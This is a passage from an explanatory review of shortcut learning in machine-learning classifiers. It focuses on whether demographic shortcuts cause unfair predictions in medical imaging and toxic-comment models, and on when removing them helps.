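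In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 models trained in different ways. They found that a model's preference for shape was not enough to predict how well it would generalise across different kinds of test. Shape may still matter for robustness, but a developer who wants a model to cope with blur or noise has better reason to vary the training images than to encourage a preference for shape.

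The claim that networks prefer texture is disputed. Burgert and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that testing networks on images with conflicting cues distorts the results, because it forces a choice between cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much performance fell. By this measure, standard networks relied mostly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts of an object. This is compatible with the earlier evidence of a texture preference if a network can recognise an object from its local shape but follows the texture when the two conflict. Either way, the categories "texture" and "shape" are too coarse to determine whether a network has learned a shortcut.

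### Shortcuts and adversarial attacks

The best-known evidence for a link between shortcuts and adversarial attacks comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). They took small photographs from ten classes and changed each one's pixels very slightly, until a trained network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, which became its new label. To a person, most of the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled as a cat.

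A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, while guessing would give 10%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that people cannot see but that indicate the class in ordinary photographs. An attack works by altering these patterns.

The patterns that adversarial attacks exploit partly fit the definition of a shortcut, since they fail under an attack that leaves the object recognisable to a person. But unlike a background or a hospital marker, they predict the label well in ordinary photographs. Balancing and Group DRO need examples in which the cue suggests the wrong label, and nobody has a natural group of photographs in which these patterns do that. So there is little reason to expect a model that no longer relies on backgrounds to resist these attacks.

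*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Ang Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the invisible patterns look more like shortcuts. The patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images, while features such as an object's outline remained useful across these methods. The patterns may therefore be partly a product of how people usually train classifiers.

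The standard defence against adversarial attacks, which alter images to fool a network, is to train the network on the altered images. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found that this training can make a network rely more on shortcuts, and proved it for simple linear models.

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let a core feature *c* and a spurious feature *s* both equal *y* in the training data. The model's output is *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*s*. With weights (1, 0) it uses only the core feature, and with (0.5, 0.5) it uses both equally. Both models give the right output on the training data. Now suppose an attacker can shift the two features by a total distance of ε:

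- With weights (1, 0), the attacker can change the output by up to ε.
- With weights (0.5, 0.5), the attacker can change it by at most ε · √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71ε.

Training against this attack therefore favours the model that also uses the spurious feature. If the spurious feature later reverses, that model's output is 0.5*y* − 0.5*y* = 0, so it can no longer tell the classes apart. The model that uses only the core feature is still right every time.

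The result depends on the kind of attack. If the attacker can instead shift each feature separately by up to ε, the output can change by at most ε · (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|). This is ε for both models, so spreading the weight doesn't help. But if the spurious feature is twice as large, with *s* = 2*y*, the weights (0, 0.5) also fit the training data, and the attacker can then change the output by only 0.5ε. Training against this attack would favour a model that ignores the core feature. Moayeri and colleagues prove more generally that training against this second kind of attack increases reliance on the spurious feature only when that feature has the larger scale.

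They also used five photograph collections, including Waterbirds, to test 20 networks trained on attacked images. These networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. Where the spurious correlation still held in the test data, it could make a network harder to attack. A developer who removes the background as a cue may therefore make the network easier to attack, and one who trains against attacks should check whether the network now relies more on the background.

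## Do shortcuts cause unfair predictions, and does removing them help?

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested standard classifiers on three large chest X-ray datasets and on a fourth that combined several sources. The classifiers consistently labelled ill patients as healthy more often if they belonged to an under-served group, such as Black or female patients. In practice, these errors could delay treatment.

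A demographic shortcut is one possible explanation. For it to be correct, and for shortcut removal to be the remedy, four things have to be true:

1. The network encodes the protected attribute, meaning that its internal representation contains information about it.
2. The network uses this information to predict disease.
3. This use causes the fairness gap.
4. Removing the information, or the network's reliance on it, closes the gap.

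Networks almost certainly encode protected attributes. Most of the dispute is about whether they use these attributes to make predictions, and how much of the gap between groups this explains.

### What networks can tell about a patient

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, a task most radiologists believe is almost impossible. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also worked on images from hospitals outside their training data.

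Gichoya and colleagues looked for a simpler characteristic that could explain how networks recognise a patient's race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses predicted it with at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the X-rays. Bone density differs on average between Black and white patients, but networks still recognised Black patients with an AUROC of about 0.95 after the researchers removed bone-density information from the images.

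The researchers also could not trace the signal for race to one part of the image. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole, so masking part of the image would not hide race. Networks did better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels, and scored 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images.

Race may be harder to recognise in other kinds of images. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they predicted race less accurately and generalised poorly to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

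### What a probe measures

Gichoya and colleagues trained most of these networks specifically to recognise race. To find out whether a network trained to detect disease also encodes race, researchers use a probe. They freeze the trained network and replace its last layer with a new one, which they train to predict race from the same representation. The more accurate this new layer is, the more strongly the network encodes race.

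A probe can show that the representation contains information about race, but not that the original last layer used it. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The disease score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, while the patient's race depends only on *x*₁ − *x*₂. A probe would recover race perfectly, but raising *x*₁ by 1 and lowering *x*₂ by 1 changes the racial signal without changing the disease score.

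Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that this is a practical problem. They applied the same probe for race to four networks, using X-rays from CheXpert:

| What the network had learned before | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect disease in patients of all three groups | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
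| To detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| To classify everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network never trained on X-rays encoded race as strongly as the networks trained to detect disease did, and even one with random weights preserved much of the signal. The probe therefore mostly measured what the images contain, and revealed little about what the networks had learned from detecting disease. Glocker and colleagues compare it to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity. If a probe finds no information about race, the last layer has none to use, but finding some is not evidence that the layer uses it.

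They also questioned how much of the fairness gap the model causes. In CheXpert, their network wrongly gave a "no finding" result to 23% of Black patients with an abnormality, compared with 20% of White patients with one. When they resampled the test set so that the groups had similar sizes, ages and rates of disease, the figure was 20% for both. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston, the same adjustment changed the figures from 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients to 21% and 20%.

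Some of the apparent effect of race may be an effect of age. Black patients in the CheXpert test set were on average seven years younger than White patients, and the network's outputs for younger patients tended towards "no finding". However, relying on age could itself be a shortcut.

Resampling did not remove every gap. Among patients with fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), the network detected it in 71% of Black patients and 77% of White patients before resampling, and in 72% and 78% after. When Glocker and colleagues inspected the network's representation, they found no strong evidence that it used race, but they warn that this kind of inspection can miss weak links.

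### Changing the encoding to see whether fairness changes

A more direct test is to change how strongly a network encodes an attribute and see whether its fairness changes too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for age in four steps:

1. They gave a disease network a second output, which predicts the patient's age from the same representation.
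2. They trained both outputs together and multiplied the corrections from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly. A negative one pushes age out of the representation, as in adversarial training. Zero gives ordinary training.
3. They repeated this with 25 factors and five random starting points for each, which produced 125 networks.
4. They measured each network's encoding and fairness, and calculated the rank correlation between the two.

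How strongly a network encodes age was measured by training a probe to predict age from the network's internal features, with a larger average error meaning weaker encoding. On the NIH chest X-rays, guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. A network trained in the ordinary way to detect pleural effusion had an error of 11.9 years, so it encoded age only weakly.

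To measure fairness, they fitted curves for how the true- and false-positive rates change with age. The average size of the two slopes, *s*, is zero if neither rate changes steadily with age. Over Δ years, the odds change by a factor of e^(*s*Δ), so *s* = 0.02 means a 22% change in the odds per decade.

Brown and colleagues also varied how useful age was as a cue for effusion. They made a biased dataset by preferentially dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and a balanced one in which patients with and without effusion had similar ages.

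| Training data | How much older patients with effusion were | Correlation between probe error and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks that encoded age less were fairer. The correlation was weak in the original data, strong in the biased data and absent in the balanced data. We would expect this pattern if the networks used age as a shortcut whenever it helped predict the label.

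Training on the biased data raised the average AUROC from 0.882 to 0.901, because age helped predict the diagnosis, but it made the networks much less fair. Removing age information from the representation roughly halved the unfairness and slightly lowered performance. Balancing the data worked better: the networks were fairer than those trained on the original data and had about the same AUROC (0.883).

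The clearest result comes from comparing networks that encoded age equally strongly, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The 24 such networks trained on balanced data had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade of life, while the 43 trained on biased data had one of 47%. The networks knew about equally much about age, but only those trained on biased data had a reason to use it. (These percentages are changes in odds. If a network detects 80% of cases at one age, a 47% increase in the odds means that it detects about 85% of cases in patients ten years older.)

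These experiments are good evidence that a demographic shortcut can cause a fairness gap, but Brown and colleagues had created the strong correlation themselves. They tested race on CheXpert data that they had not altered, and networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair in detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.469, positive this time because they measured encoding by AUROC instead of by error. Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

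The opposite case was a network that recognises skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly. It was also much worse at finding acne in older patients, with a disparity of up to 53% per decade. Changing how strongly the network encoded age had no significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07), even though age looked like an obvious shortcut. Brown and colleagues conclude that the main cause was probably something else, such as acne looking different at different ages or less reliable labels for some patients.

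The acne result does not rule out a shortcut, since −0.177 is not far from the −0.224 taken as evidence of one in the original X-ray data. The test also shows only whether encoding affects fairness, not how much of the gap it explains. Pushing age out of a representation can also remove signs of disease related to age, and that loss could itself change fairness. Even so, the acne case shows that a correlated attribute, strong encoding and a large fairness gap are not enough to diagnose a demographic shortcut.

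### Encoding and fairness at one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. The training methods included ordinary training, balancing, Group DRO and adversarial removal.

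Their fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often the network missed an illness. They compared patients aged 80 to 100 with those aged 18 to 40, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. For each of the following combinations, networks that encoded the attribute more strongly also had larger gaps:

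| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

Removing the shortcut worked well on new images from the same hospital. Ordinary networks missed cardiomegaly at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest groups. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests on skin and eye images. They did not study applications outside medicine.

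A model can keep a stable AUROC and still get worse in other ways. On the "no finding" task, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues predicts this kind of conflict when groups differ in how often they are ill. The fairer networks also had lower average precision, a measure that depends on how many of the flagged patients belong to the class. A hospital that reads the scores as risks could therefore be worse off with the "fairer" model. Equal error rates can also come from making predictions worse for everyone.

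### Why encoding predicts unfairness in one dataset but not across datasets

Yang and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.82 between encoding and unfairness, whereas Brown and colleagues concluded that encoding is a poor indicator of unfairness. The two findings are compatible. Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data, and Brown and colleagues found a similar link within their biased dataset, but not when they compared networks trained on different datasets.

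A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the signs of disease are unrelated to the patient's group. The best prediction on data like the training data is then

log-odds of disease = evidence from the signs of disease + ln[P(group | ill) / P(group | healthy)]

where the first term also includes how common the disease is. If the group is equally common among ill and healthy patients, the second term is ln 1 = 0. Ordinary training then has no reason to use the group, however strongly the network encodes it. If 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy belong to the group, the term is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which can easily outweigh the evidence from the image. A network that can only guess the group gains less from it.

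How much a network can exploit an attribute therefore depends on both how strongly it encodes the attribute and how the attribute is associated with the label. Within one dataset the association is fixed, so networks that encode the attribute more strongly can exploit it more. Across datasets the association varies, and it can matter far more than the encoding. Most of the demographic groups in Yang and colleagues' training data had significantly different disease rates, so their networks had an association they could exploit. An auditor who finds that a network encodes race therefore learns little from this without also knowing how race is related to the label in the training data.

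Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, with 24 patient characteristics, ten findings and six pretrained networks, again on MIMIC-CXR. They removed the part of the representation that a linear model could use to predict a characteristic, trained a new disease classifier on the rest and measured the drop in AUROC.

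| Characteristic | How well a probe recovers it (AUROC) | Drop in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers depended most on heart failure and hardly at all on sex, although sex was the easiest characteristic to recover. Across all combinations of characteristic and finding, the strength of the association between the two explained 50.6% of the variation in these drops. Among characteristics with two values, encoding explained only a further 0.6%.

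Kim and colleagues also measured the fairness gap for each finding, defined as the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among four racial groups. Removing race barely changed the average gap, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), two conditions associated with race, widened it to 0.079. They concluded that the gap was more likely to reflect differences in the groups' findings and how these look than direct use of race.

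This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who used images from the same hospital, but the two teams measured different gaps. An AUROC within one group depends only on how the network ranks the patients in that group. Suppose a shortcut lowers every Black patient's disease score by 0.2. Their ranking and AUROC stay the same, but the network misses more of the ill patients because their scores now fall below the threshold. Linear removal of a group label mainly corrects such uniform shifts, so it should have little effect on AUROCs within groups, even if it would reduce the gap in missed diagnoses.

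The removal was also incomplete. A nonlinear probe could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more flexible classifier might have used the remaining information. Kim and colleagues kept the pretrained networks frozen, while Yang and colleagues trained theirs on the diagnostic tasks. The 2026 results are good evidence that a simple classifier can encode race strongly and barely use it, but weaker evidence that removing race cannot reduce underdiagnosis.

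### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on five other collections of chest X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, they correlated the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on the other collections. The correlation was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more. It was as high as 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax with sex and race, meaning that networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

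Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CheXpert, where it wrongly gave ill women and ill men a "no finding" result at almost exactly the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, which created a gap of 3.2 points that an audit at the original hospital could not have revealed.

If fairness at the original hospital is an unreliable guide to fairness elsewhere, developers need another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only data from the original hospital. They considered only models with a satisfactory AUROC and measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was at the new site than that of the fairest model available there. On average over 42 combinations of site, task and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least about the attribute worked better than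 choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial removal (DANN) did best.

This can be true even though a network that encodes race does not necessarily use it. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can still recognise race at hospitals they were not trained on. A network that uses race can therefore go on using it at a new site where race and disease are related differently. Its errors may balance between groups at the original site, for instance if the shortcut compensates for scans that are harder to read in one group, but there is no reason to expect them to balance elsewhere. A network that encodes little about race is less likely to fail in this way. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both of their results.

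Three problems limit how far the selection rule can be relied on. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but comparing 42 results with 42 others cannot produce such a value. They presumably compared 1,000 resamples of the same results, which would greatly overstate the certainty. Only one of the five outside collections, CheXpert, records race, so the evidence on race at new sites comes from it alone. Finally, the rule identifies only which network did better on average, and that network may still be unfair.

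Adversarial removal may also have done well partly because it was incomplete, and Parikh and colleagues suspect the same of earlier successes. Partial removal may therefore work best, but nobody has shown how to find the right amount without data from the new site.

### Making demographics harder to see

Adversarial removal needs demographic labels for the training images. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried a simpler approach. They distorted chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR by rotating them up to 90 degrees, slanting and shrinking them, and applying a fisheye effect. They hoped this would make demographic features harder to learn while leaving the signs of disease recognisable.

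They first trained networks to recognise demographics on the original and on the distorted images. Then they trained networks to detect ten findings and measured how much error rates differed between groups.

| Attribute | AUROC for recognising it, original images | AUROC for recognising it, distorted images | Disparity in error rate, original | Disparity in error rate, distorted | Relative change |
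|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.71 to 0.83 | 0.055 | 0.052 | −5% |
| Age | 0.80 to 0.97 | 0.58 to 0.84 | 0.208 | 0.179 | −14% |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.027 | 0.021 | −22% |

The absolute changes are smaller than the relative changes suggest. The disparity between racial groups fell by only 0.003, and its 95% confidence interval hardly moved, from 0.010–0.100 to 0.007–0.097. However, the difference in AUROC between age groups rose from 0.114 to 0.125, and the difference in calibration between racial groups rose from 0.015 to 0.018.

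The results also don't fit the explanation very well. The distortions hid race much better than sex, but the disparity fell least for race and most for sex. The disease networks trained on distorted images did encode less demographic information, which may still explain part of the reduction. But training on more varied images can also improve a network in ways unrelated to demographics.

The reductions were larger when the networks detected Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The disparity in error rates fell from 0.273 to 0.128 between age groups and from 0.258 to 0.178 between the sexes. However, the test set had only 243 scans, and neither age nor sex was significantly associated with Alzheimer's disease in these data, so there was no clear demographic shortcut to remove. The improvement probably had another cause or was partly due to chance. The study shows that distortion can hide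 demographic information, but it gives only weak evidence that this makes diagnoses fairer.

### Evidence from faces and toxic comments

Outside medicine, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, tried to reduce gender bias in networks that classify celebrity faces. During training they added an artificial cue to each image's representation, all zeros for one gender and all ones for the other. Because this cue is so easy to use, the network should rely on it instead of learning to read gender from the face. When the network is in use, every image gets the same value, 0.5, so the cue no longer carries information.

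| Task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, artificial cue | Gender bias, ordinary training | Gender bias, artificial cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 78.8% | 91.5% | 40.8% | 10.1% |
| Attractiveness | 76.7% | 77.3% | 26.2% | 24.1% |

The network became fairer and more accurate at predicting blond hair, but almost nothing changed for attractiveness. When Zhang and colleagues then switched the artificial cue from one gender to the other, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.26 for blond hair but only 0.01 for attractiveness. The method had reduced bias only where the network had learned to rely on the cue. This supports the view that using gender causes the bias, at least for blond hair. It also shows that a removal method can fail without any obvious sign during training. Zhang and colleagues developed a second version that forces the network to give the cue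 more weight.

Online comments are another test case, because comments about some groups are abusive more often than others. In CivilComments, a collection of comments on news articles, people labelled about 28% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. A classifier can therefore learn to treat mentions of a group as a sign of toxicity, and flag harmless comments about it. The groups here are the people the comments discuss, not the people who wrote them.

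Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, deliberately made this problem worse. The mention of a group matched the toxic label in 80% of cases in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of cases in the test set. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features that relate to the label in the same way in both training sets.

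For comments about Black people, accuracy on the test set rose from 48.2% to 58.1%, and the average gap in error rates fell from 49.6 to 29.8 percentage points. For comments about Muslims, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 57.0% and the gap fell from 48.8 to 32.5 points. Accuracy also rose for comments about LGBTQ people, but not for comments about neurodiverse people. On data like the training data, the method lowered accuracy by about 3 to 6 points. So fairness and robustness improved together when the correlation reversed, as expected from the causal argument, but large gaps remained.

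Adragna and colleagues found that the fairer classifier also relied on a shortcut, the length of the comment, which was related to toxicity in much the same way in both training sets. Length is probably a less harmful cue than the mention of a group, but it does not make a comment toxic. A model can therefore become fairer by replacing a demographic shortcut with another superficial rule.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text. A language model proposes patterns, such as the presence of certain words, and writes a small program to check comments for each one. Statistical tests then select the patterns that are associated with a label. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, the system edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, then measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

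Like the research on X-rays, this last step distinguishes the information that is available from the information a model uses. In the training data for a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when one pattern of words like "always" and "never" was present. Neither of the two language models tested, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on that pattern. BERT relied on three other patterns that RoBERTa did not use, although both had trained on the same examples.

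On CivilComments, the system found ten patterns, six of which contained words for demographic groups. Both models used all ten, at least when the system removed patterns together. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns in place of group labels for Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. For BERT, average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. This evidence is stronger than that from the 2020 experiment in that Ravuru and Srivastava did not have to create an artificial correlation and checked that the models used the patterns before removing them.

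The results of another correction method also depend on which errors are counted. This method trains the main model alongside a simple model that sees only the shortcut patterns, to make the main model less likely to learn them. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two sets of patterns for this method. With their own set, BERT relied less on the mention of a demographic group. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight groups than it did with the other set, but missed more toxic comments about each of them.

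## When does removing a shortcut leave unfairness in place or make it worse?

A fairness gap can come from a demographic shortcut, but also from wrong labels, too little data about a group, or real differences between groups. Brown and colleagues found no clear evidence that a shortcut caused the age gap in their acne classifier. When the cause is not a shortcut, removing information about the group sometimes does harm. Even when a shortcut is the cause, removing it can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

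### Biased labels

Amazon trained its hiring tool on past human decisions, and the tool came to prefer men. Hiding applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. If the labels record whom recruiters chose rather than who would do the job well, gender will predict the label at every company where recruiters have the same preference. A model that relies on gender will not fail on data from those companies, so an ordinary robustness test would not expose this reliance.

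Defenders of the 2020 thesis can reply that the tool still learned a shortcut, because its designers wanted to find good employees and a test with labels for job performance would show that it had learned something else. That seems right, but someone has to collect those labels, and performance reviews may have the same bias.

A model can inherit this kind of bias without using the protected attribute. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future health costs without taking race as an input. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. *The Unfairness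 of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes this as a regular problem with triage systems that use cost as a proxy for illness, because unequal access to care produces unequal costs.

Hiding the group can correct for biased labels. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 per chronic condition on patients in group A and $600 on patients in group B, and the groups are equally large and equally ill. A model that can distinguish the groups will predict $600 per condition for group B. A model that uses only the number of conditions will predict about $800 per condition for everyone, which gives equally ill patients equal priority. But if the model is also given the number of doctor visits, and group B has less access to doctors, its predictions for group B will be too low again. The number of visits is a legitimate predictor of cost, so removing demographic shortcuts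 would leave it in place. The remedy is to train the model to predict something closer to illness than cost is.

Labels for medical images can be biased in less obvious ways. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports more accurately in some languages than in others. A classifier trained on these labels would learn the errors along with the disease, and those errors would be scored as correct on a test set labelled by the same language model.

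### Too little data, or poorer data

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In a follow-up audit the next year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions that lowered error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points and also reduced overall error. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

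These audits measured errors, not causes, so they do not rule out a shortcut. But a model can do badly on a group simply because it has seen few examples of it. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, split the gap between two groups' error rates into parts:

gap = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

N is noise in the labels, B is systematic error that remains however often the model is retrained on new samples, and V is error that varies with the particular training sample. Large image networks fit their training images almost perfectly, and most datasets have only one label per image, so N and B are close to zero by this measure. The gap is then roughly |V_A − V_B|, and the way to reduce it is to collect more varied data for the group with the higher error. (Treating N as zero assumes that the recorded labels are right, which is exactly what fails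 in the hiring and health-cost cases.)

More data helps less when the measurements are worse for one group. During the COVID-19 pandemic, pulse oximeters overestimated blood oxygen in patients from ethnic minorities, which delayed their treatment. On chest X-rays, breast tissue can obscure what lies behind it. A good model should be less certain about obscured images, and a method that forces the model's outputs to look the same for women and men would hide that uncertainty.

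Geirhos and colleagues count neglect of minorities as a shortcut strategy, so they could call collecting more data a way of removing a shortcut. But methods that remove a particular cue don't apply here, because there is no such cue.

### When the attribute matters for the outcome

Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men. A classifier that gave positive results to the same share of both would be wrong about many people, but one with the right rates would reveal something about patients' sex through its predictions alone. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue against requiring models not to encode demographic attributes. The problem grows with the number of diseases a model detects. If each is somewhat more common in one group, the combined diagnoses can identify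 a patient's group quite well, even if the model uses only signs of disease.

Matching the representations only among people with the same diagnosis avoids this, but doesn't account for differences in severity between the groups. Suppose 50% of the ill patients in group 1 have a severe form of the disease, compared with 80% in group 2. If the representation must have the same distribution in both groups, it can either ignore severity or give some severe cases in group 2 the same code as mild cases in group 1. If the codes are ordered by severity, this would happen to 30% of the ill patients in group 2. The model would then treat similar patients differently because of their group, which the requirement was meant to prevent.

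Petersen and colleagues add that encoding a patient's group may even be useful. A network can learn a continuous representation of the aspects of sex or ancestry that matter for the diagnosis, which may suit nonbinary or mixed-race patients better than fixed categories. They admit that this picture is idealised.

Parikh and colleagues tested the argument on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half of the positive examples from one group to widen the difference in prevalence, then compared ordinary training with training that removed group information, either completely or only within each label. The table shows three of the seven tasks. The calibration gap is how much the groups differ in the distance between average predicted risk and actual frequency.

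| Task | Training | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | Complete removal | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| | Removal within each label | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| | Complete removal | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| | Removal within each label | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-ray) | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
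| | Complete removal | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Removal within each label | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Complete removal increased the equalized-odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets, all but COMPAS. On both X-ray tasks, it reduced the gap and barely lowered AUROC, but calibration got worse. The harm is therefore clear for most of the tabular datasets but much less clear for medical images, which the original argument was about. This may be partly because removal was less complete on the X-rays, where a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.62.

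A theorem from 2026 sets a limit for every method of this kind. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if an outcome is more common in one group, features that have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and within each outcome, carry no information about the outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, the trade-off is

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

where ε is the difference between the groups in the share of positive decisions, ρ is the larger of the gaps in true- and false-positive rates, and p_A and p_B are the frequencies of the outcome. The left side measures how informative the decisions are. Take the earlier screening example, in which 50% of one group and 20% of the other were ill. The model flagged 45% and 24%, so ε is 0.21, and its error rates were equal, so ρ is 0. The limit is 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7, and the model's 80% − 10% is exactly that. It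 could not have become more informative without a larger gap of one kind or the other. When Matsui Smola and Smola tested three well-known methods for learning fair features on income and COMPAS data, most results were well below the limit, so there is room for better methods even if perfect ones are impossible.

The best defence of the 2020 thesis is that it requires models to follow the intended rule, not to ignore protected attributes, and the intended rule for breast cancer takes sex into account. Removing a shortcut would then mean matching the model's reliance on sex to the causal effect of sex on the disease. Parikh and colleagues come close to this position. They recommend reducing the encoding to the minimum needed for accurate, robust and fair prediction, and found that all their ordinarily trained models encoded more than that.

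I think this reply works in principle, but it is hard to apply. Sex affects a chest X-ray through torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and sometimes the appearance of the disease. Someone has to decide which of these effects a model may use, and then separate them in the image. As of 2023, Petersen and colleagues knew of no work in medical imaging that had done this.

### Removal can cost some groups more than others

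Removing a cue can reduce accuracy even when the remaining features fully determine the answer. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows why, using a linear model with more features than training examples.

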